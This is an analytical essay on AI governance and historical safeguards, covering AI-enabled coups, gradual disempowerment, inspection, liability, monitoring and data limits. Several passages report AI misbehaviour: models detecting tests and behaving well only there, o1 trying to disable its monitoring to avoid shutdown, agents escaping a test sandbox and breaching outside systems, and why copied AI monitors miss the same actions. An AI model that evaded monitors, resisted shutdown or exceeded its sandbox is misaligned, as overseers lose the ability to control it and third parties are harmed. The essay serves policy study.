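A ruler who wants to seize power or persecute a minority has always needed soldiers, police and clerks. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this need. A head of state might replace officials with AI systems that obey only him. A few insiders at an AI company might give its models a hidden loyalty that would take effect once the army adopted them. A small group might keep the best models to itself and use them to plan a takeover. None of this requires the AI to be misaligned with the people who control it.

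In August 1991 hardline Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. An army of machines would have attacked unless someone had designed it to refuse. The argument is therefore that AI could remove an old safeguard, the ability of people to refuse orders. This would not require superintelligence, only machines that could do the work of clerks and soldiers well enough.

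The historical part of the argument is well supported. More Jews in hiding survived where Dutch policemen let them go. The evidence that AI is already removing this kind of protection is thin. Chinese police departments hired fewer officers after they bought facial recognition. But they still needed officers to make arrests, and the campaign in Xinjiang relied on large numbers of them. No government has a robot force that could replace its police. It is also easy to overrate how much protection would be lost to AI, because most officials in most persecutions did as they were told.

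AI might refuse more consistently than people do. A ruler can replace an unwilling official with a willing one, as the Roosevelt administration did with the director of the census. That would not work with copies of a model trained not to help with a coup, because every copy would have the same training. But whoever controls the training could remove the refusal from every copy at once. The safeguard, which used to depend on thousands of people, would then depend on a handful at one company.

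Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower version of the problem in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, a state might get most of its revenue from a few AI companies and have less reason to please its citizens. The companies could use their wealth to influence the law in ways that make them richer. People would still vote, but strikes would no longer have any effect. This could happen without a coup, and each step might look sensible.

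Kulveit and colleagues draw on research into states that depend on oil revenue, which often tax their citizens lightly and are not very accountable to them. The comparison identifies a plausible cause, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Some political scientists doubt that oil weakens democracy at all. The theory also assumes that AI will replace most human labour, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into new work, including controlling AI. American unemployment was below 5 percent, according to figures from Thompson that Narayanan and Kapoor cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. This suggests that AI had not begun to replace labour on a large scale by May 2026, but it is poor evidence about what would happen if it did.

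### Precedents that support alarm

In January 2026, the economist James Miller used history to warn about superintelligence, though most people who argue from history do so to reassure. He listed thirteen ways a superintelligence could go wrong and matched each with past cases. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire with a small expedition, and Francisco Pizarro took the Inca empire with a few hundred men. The British East India Company began as a trading firm and came to rule much of India. Miller concluded that a system with better planning and coordination could take control of a society far larger than itself.

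In Mexico and Peru, however, disease and local allies helped the invaders enormously, as did a civil war in Peru. It is hard to say how much of the result came from superior skill, the part that would carry over to AI. Miller also chose conquests that succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of the party are known to have reached Mexico, eight years later. Including failures would better show how often a small, capable force wins.

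Miller's cases of systems that nobody dares switch off are closer to the problem. The protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks dates from 1989 and has no built-in security, but replacing it all at once would cut everyone off. The same difficulty applies directly to AI, because it depends on how many people rely on a system, not on how clever it is. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025, users protested and the company restored it. OpenAI then retired it from ChatGPT the following February, so users' attachment only delayed its removal.

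*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026) accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison but uses it to argue against optimism. Farming eventually fed far more people, but for thousands of years farmers had worse health than the hunter-gatherers before them. Industry eventually made people richer, but death rates in fast-growing British towns were very high in the mid-nineteenth century. The essay acknowledges that vaccines and sanitation did good almost immediately, but suggests that technologies which mainly increase production or coordination benefit the powerful first.

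The essay acknowledges weaknesses in how it chose its cases. It starts from two that had already inspired its conclusion, and it found more by asking ChatGPT a question that it admits was leading. It also wrongly states that more than a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840. The real share was far lower, because many people in manufacturing still worked at home or in small workshops. The central point still holds, because economic historians broadly agree that early farmers and people in industrial towns suffered. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of it. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay mentions the harsh conditions of the Industrial Revolution and ranks inequality, surveillance and authoritarian rule above runaway AI.

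### The claims under the four meanings of "new"

These writers often seem to contradict one another because they use "new" in different senses. The table lists each main claim under the sense it mostly concerns.

| What might be new | Claims that it is new | Claims that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| The cause | Joseph: agents may act with nobody in charge of them | Lazar and colleagues: people who misuse AI are the nearer danger. Kroll and colleagues: accidents still come from how organisations work |
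| The scale or speed | Wiener: a machine may act before anyone can stop it. AI Futures Project: AI may speed up its own development. Eubanks: software spreads faster than poorhouses did | Narayanan: AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did |
| The people affected | The 2023 statement: everyone could die. Miller: all of humanity could be conquered | Benjamin: automation repeats old racial inequality. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*: those who live through the change pay for it, as before |
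| Whether old remedies work | Bostrom: good behaviour in tests proves little. *AI-Enabled Coups* and *Gradual Disempowerment*: the powerful may no longer need people who could refuse | Narayanan and Kapoor: liability, inspection and resilience can manage the risks |

A reader can agree with the middle column in one row and the right-hand column in another without contradiction. For example, someone might agree with Kroll and colleagues that AI accidents have ordinary organisational causes and still fear that a government with obedient machines would no longer need willing police.

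## Which safeguards carry over to AI

A safeguard that worked on boilers or aircraft should also work on AI if the conditions behind its success still hold. Some do. Developers log what their agents do, so they can often trace a harm to its source, though outsiders seldom see the logs. AI failures so far have been small enough to learn from. In democracies, people can take a developer or a government agency to court. Other conditions are weaker. Insurers know little about what AI accidents will cost, and when software does a job, fewer people can refuse to carry it out.

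| Safeguard | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory inspection and technical codes | Carries over if changed | Inspectors can check a developer's controls, but no test reliably predicts how a model will behave in use |
| Liability and insurance | Carries over if changed | Courts can make a developer pay for ordinary harms, but one flaw could cause more losses at once than anyone could cover |
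| Independent investigation and near-miss reporting | Carries over | Agents leave records, and most of their failures have done little damage |
| Manual fallback and mechanical backups | Carries over | They work whatever the AI does, if people maintain them |
| A second copy of the same AI as a backup | Fails | Both copies are likely to make the same mistake |
| Limits on data collection | Carries over if changed | Software can infer what nobody recorded, so the limits must also cover how agencies link and use data |
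| Appeal to courts | Carries over if changed | A ruling on one person's case does not stop a system that affects thousands |
| Refusal by the people who must act | Fails where AI does their work | A government no longer needs those people to cooperate |

### The rules by December 2026

Governments have written AI versions of several of these safeguards, though some do not apply yet. The European Union has the strongest powers. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

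In the United States, three states have set the rules for developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of the duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue.

| Rule | Main duties | Legal force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model; assess and reduce serious risks if it is among the most capable | Binding since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
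| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Binding since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Binding from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly outside audit | Some duties from January 2027, audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
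| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary | None |

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. No court can enforce the accord. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that an earlier executive order had set up another voluntary scheme for advanced models.

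The Trump administration opposes state laws on AI developers, and Congress could replace them with a weaker national rule, much as happened with tobacco. Bommasani and colleagues recount that a South Dakota bill would have put a skull and crossbones on cigarette packets. Tobacco companies fought the bill and lobbied for the one-line warning that the federal government required from 1966. That federal rule overrode the states' stronger efforts.

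### Codes, audits and the problem of standards

Steamboat inspection probably saved many lives after 1852, when Congress told inspectors what to test. Bommasani and colleagues regard building codes as a similar success. In California, a step must be at most 7.5 inches high and at least 10 inches deep, which anyone can check with a tape measure. They also cite seat belts, which the federal government required in new cars from 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern design. According to a federal estimate, belts have since saved over 8,900 lives a year. Yet in a 1984 poll, 65 percent of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them.

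Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons have limits. AI is changing too fast for a debate that lasts decades. A state can enforce rules on stairs within its borders, whereas people can use an AI model from anywhere. Drivers can reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on a whole society.

Pesticide regulation may be a better model for AI. American regulators study a pesticide's effects before farmers may use it, can grant a conditional approval, and reconsider the approval as evidence accumulates. A regulator could likewise approve an AI model for limited uses and withdraw the approval after an incident. This would suit AI because a model's behaviour depends partly on the tools and instructions that customers later give it. However, developers update their models often, while a pesticide remains the same chemical after approval,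 so the regulator would need to decide which updates require a new review.

Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory inspection in the United States. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from documents that developers write themselves to independent verification. Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* explains that an auditor with expertise in AI safety will check each year whether a large developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

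These audits will resemble an audit of a company's accounts more than a boiler inspection. Each developer writes its own safety framework and sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, so an auditor could confirm that a company had followed a weak plan. The developer also chooses the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as when steamboat owners paid their inspectors.

TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. His reply shows that developers will be able to hire an auditor, but two auditors might still reach opposite conclusions about the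 same company. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill despite TechNet's objection.

One response is to delay detailed rules until governments understand AI better. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should spend heavily on expertise and access to information now, but avoid strict rules that could soon be out of date. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which personal computers made largely obsolete almost at once. The history of boilers partly supports this approach, since the Franklin Institute's experiments came before any effective law. But explosions killed people for another decade and a half, so the research did not protect anyone until Congress acted on it.

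### Inspecting an AI developer like a boiler

Suppose an inspector visits a company that is about to release an AI agent. A boiler inspector could measure the plate, look up the strength of the steel and calculate a safe pressure. The simplest thing to calculate for an AI model is the amount of computation used to train it, which is roughly:

calculations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text it uses. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶, calculations, just enough for the three state laws to apply. But this figure measures size and cost better than danger. Two models of the same size could behave very differently if the developer had trained only one to persist when blocked.

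The inspector would learn more from the company's controls. She could get definite answers about whether agents in a sandbox can reach the internet, who can copy the model's weights, and how quickly staff stop a run after an alert. An inspector who examined OpenAI's network in June 2026 might have noticed that all the supposedly isolated agents shared a package server.

The inspector would also want to test the agent's behaviour, where the comparison with boilers is weaker. Suppose the agent completes *n* independent test runs without doing anything forbidden. If its true rate of forbidden actions is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so she can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

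| Clean test runs | Highest rate still plausible | Forbidden actions this could mean in a billion runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

A large developer may run its agents billions of times. Ordinary testing could therefore rule out frequent misbehaviour but not rare, serious breaches.

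Even these figures hold only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. A boiler cannot detect a test, but Bommasani and colleagues report evidence that models often can. If a model recognises a share *d* of its tests and behaves well in those, the inspector will observe a failure rate of only *p* × (1 − *d*). With *p* at 1 in 100 and *d* at 90 percent, she would observe 1 in 1,000. She could not correct for this without knowing *d*.

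A failed test is therefore better evidence than a passed one. Bommasani and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable its monitoring in 5 percent of runs when given information suggesting that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Both results can be interpreted without knowing how often models recognise tests.

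The old water test for boilers let a weak shell fail safely. An AI test similarly needs a sealed environment in which an agent can fail without hurting anyone. ExploitGym lacked one, so an inspector should check the test environment before testing the model.

A company with annual worldwide revenue of €50 billion could be fined at most 3 percent of that revenue, or €1.5 billion, for a serious violation of the EU's rules. That is about 11 days' revenue, or 15 percent of annual profit if the company makes €10 billion a year. But a company that expected only a 10 percent chance of paying the maximum would count the threat as a cost of €150 million. It might still gain by skipping a safety check that would delay a profitable product.

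The power to keep a model off the market could be a stronger deterrent than fines. If a quarter of the company's revenue came from the EU, a ban on all its sales there would cost it about €240 million a week, exceeding the maximum fine in a little over six weeks. American penalties are much weaker. The highest penalty per violation in Illinois is $3 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every half hour.

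### Liability when one flaw hits everyone

Boiler insurers had a financial reason to insist on repairs, whereas liability punished the tobacco companies too late to protect most of their victims. The four largest companies settled with American states and territories in 1998, 34 years after the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer. Bommasani and colleagues put the payments over the first 25 years at $200 billion to $240 billion.

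Many AI accidents should be easier to trace. In both the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, records identified OpenAI's agents, and the company accepted that they were responsible. EU law also makes it easier for victims to sue. A revised directive, which member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt, treats software, including AI, as a product, and a person harmed by a defect need not prove that the product's maker was careless. However, only people can claim compensation under the directive, not companies, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. New York's and Illinois's laws let only the state attorney general seek penalties, although victims may still be able to sue under other laws.

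Insurance is harder to adapt. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of losing €1 million in a given year. It can expect to pay about €10 million a year, and if the accidents are unrelated, it will almost never pay more than €25 million. If all 1,000 companies use the same AI model and a single flaw would affect all of them, the average cost is the same, but the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of paying €1 billion. CrowdStrike's faulty update showed that one supplier's error can cause thousands of losses in a day.

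Some insurers have responded by refusing to cover AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude it from business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, offered optional clauses from January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A company without cover must pay any damages itself, which may make it more careful, but it also goes without the kind of outside inspection that boiler insurers provide.

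Legislators could require AI developers to hold insurance, as they have done for nuclear operators, and let insurers share the largest losses. Even then, liability would not adequately deter the worst accidents. A company worth €100 billion loses no more from a disaster that costs €500 billion than from one that costs €100 billion, because either would bankrupt it. Preventing such harms requires rules that apply before an accident. Liability is also a poor defence against a government that persecutes people, because that government may be the developer's customer and can protect the developer from lawsuits.

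### Learning from near misses

Airlines became much safer while pilots reported near misses and independent investigators studied crashes, although better equipment also contributed. This system of reporting and investigation needs fewer changes for AI than the other old safeguards do. AI agents leave written records, and their failures so far have been frequent enough to learn from and mild enough that people can try again. Investigators still have to check for faked results, and the reporting laws leave out many near misses.

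A short deadline would have helped in the Medicare case, where OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australian agency about a breach it had already recorded. New York's limit is 72 hours for the incidents it covers. However, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the 72 hours begin only when a developer has reason to believe that an incident has occurred. The rule would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach, and it might reward a company for not looking for incidents.

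New York also requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every quarter, of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Illinois will require reports when a model deceives its developer to escape control and thereby shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* notes that the rule excludes controlled tests. Lawyers could argue over whether a test such as ExploitGym is still "controlled" after the agents have escaped from it.

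AI still lacks an investigator with the independence and legal powers of the American crash investigators. A new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate AI systems and help New York review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. This is a good start, but reviewing a framework is different from finding out why an accident happened.

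Bommasani and colleagues use the oil industry to show what can happen when only companies hold the evidence. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute warned that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil's own scientists later projected global warming, and 63 to 83 percent of their projections proved accurate, but the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues want outsiders to be able to check AI companies' claims, though they do not claim that these companies have the same motives. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates asked AI companies to promise not to ban or sue people who test their models in good faith, because the companies' terms of service often forbid such research.

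### Backups that do not share the fault

Redundancy works when the backup cannot fail for the same reason as the main system, which was true of the Therac-20's hardware interlocks but not of FirstEnergy's backup computer.

The distinction between independent and shared failures also applies to AI systems that monitor other AI systems. If a monitor misses 1 in 100 dangerous actions, adding a fully independent monitor with the same accuracy should reduce the misses to 1 in 10,000. If the second monitor is a copy of the first, it will probably miss the same actions, so the rate will stay close to 1 in 100. Models from different companies may also share weaknesses, because developers train them with similar methods and much of the same internet text. The safest backups for a water or power system are therefore ones without AI, such as a pressure valve, a switch that software cannot override,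 or staff who regularly practise running the pumps by hand.

EU law will require some of these safeguards. Its rules for high-risk AI, which cover parts of critical infrastructure, call for human oversight and systems that can withstand errors, for instance through backup plans. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that legislators postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. A system already in use by then will generally come under the rules only if its design changes significantly. A utility that installs AI before the rules apply could therefore avoid them for years.

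### Data limits and the courts

Leaving religion out of a register protects people better than promising to keep it confidential. AI weakens this protection because software can infer a person's religion or origins from names, purchases, movements and friends. Limits on what agencies may ask now have to cover which records they may link and what they may infer as well.

The EU's AI Act has banned social scoring and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a persecuting government would probably describe its work in those terms.

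Clearview AI, an American company, shows how late a remedy can come. It copied billions of photographs from websites and sold police a tool for identifying faces. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, report that American police had used it for nearly a million searches by 2023. People sued under privacy laws, including an Illinois law on biometric data, and won a settlement worth about $50 million. Clearview could not afford to pay in cash, so it offered a share of its future value, which meant that the people whose photographs it had copied would gain if its business grew.

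Courts protected people most when they could stop a whole system, as in the Dutch SyRI case, and much less when they heard one debt at a time, as with Robodebt. The newest EU ban follows the SyRI model. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited the sale and use of AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports that people can complain to a regulator or go straight to court.

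The legal test for general-purpose image tools is whether such images are a foreseeable result and whether the provider has adequate technical safeguards against them. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) suggests that a provider would struggle to meet this test with terms of use alone. A court can therefore examine how the system works, not only what happened to one victim. Legislators could write a similar rule for software that decides on benefits or flags people to the police. The EU's high-risk rules will cover much of this software, but they have also been postponed, until December 2027. None of these rules would help where the government controls the judges.

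### Refusal by people and by machines

Some Dutch policemen saved lives by letting hidden Jews go, but governments could often replace officials who refused. When software selects the targets, writes the letters and takes the money, as it largely did in Robodebt, an employee who objects has no task to refuse. Police and soldiers can still refuse where a government needs them to make arrests.

Whistleblower laws are the nearest legal counterpart to a right to refuse work. California's law protects employees of AI developers who report serious dangers, and the EU's AI Office has opened a reporting channel for whistleblowers. These laws do not give anyone the right to refuse the work itself. They also protect developers' staff, while the people who most need to refuse may work for the police or the army.

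AI models could replace some of the lost human refusals if developers trained them not to help with persecution or a coup. No law in the EU or the three American states clearly requires this. Anthropic's attempt to forbid mass surveillance by contract led to a long court fight, and the US defence department could turn to other suppliers. A rule covering every supplier would prevent that, but a legislature would have to pass it, and a hostile government might control the legislature too. Models that refuse are worth having as an extra obstacle, provided nobody treats them as equal to a police force of thousands of people who can each refuse.

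### When safety monitoring becomes surveillance

Accident investigators want developers to keep complete records, but minorities are often safer when records about them have been destroyed. Records like those in which OpenAI found the Medicare breach may also contain what users asked, the documents they supplied and their reasons for asking. A government that obtained them could learn who had sought advice on claiming asylum or organising a protest. It could also learn more about what a person thinks than it could from a population register, which at most gives the person's religion.

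Supporters of close monitoring can cite the Medicare breach, which might never have been discovered without old logs, and OpenAI's estimate that monitoring would have given early warning of the Hugging Face attack. They can also argue that developers need to monitor machines, not customers, and that courts can control what the police receive.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about how such powers grow. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recall that terrorists' use of dynamite helped justify expanding FBI surveillance. In the 1990s, the US government proposed that encryption software include a back door that would let it read private messages. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making information online, though Congress eventually passed a narrower law against knowingly helping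 a criminal.

The resilience they prefer avoids watching everyone who uses AI, but it still involves some surveillance. For example, they suggest tracking who has access to dangerous materials, which creates another list of people. Curl and Rozenshtein treat the conflict as a real trade-off, because the ability to process large amounts of sensitive data makes AI both useful to the police and dangerous to privacy.

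Developers can avoid much of the conflict by treating tests differently from customer use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so OpenAI could have recorded everything they did without reading any customer's messages. For customers' agents, a developer could keep the agents' commands and the addresses of the computers they contacted, but delete the users' own words much sooner. It could also store names separately and release them only under a court order. That rule would protect users better if the developer also deleted the data on schedule, because a legislature can suspend confidentiality, as Congress did with the census.

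Some conflict would remain, because investigators do not know in advance which records they will need. OpenAI found the Medicare breach between 31 and 54 days after it happened. Deleting all logs after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence. Keeping them for 90 days would have preserved it, but a hostile government could then have seized three months of everybody's records.
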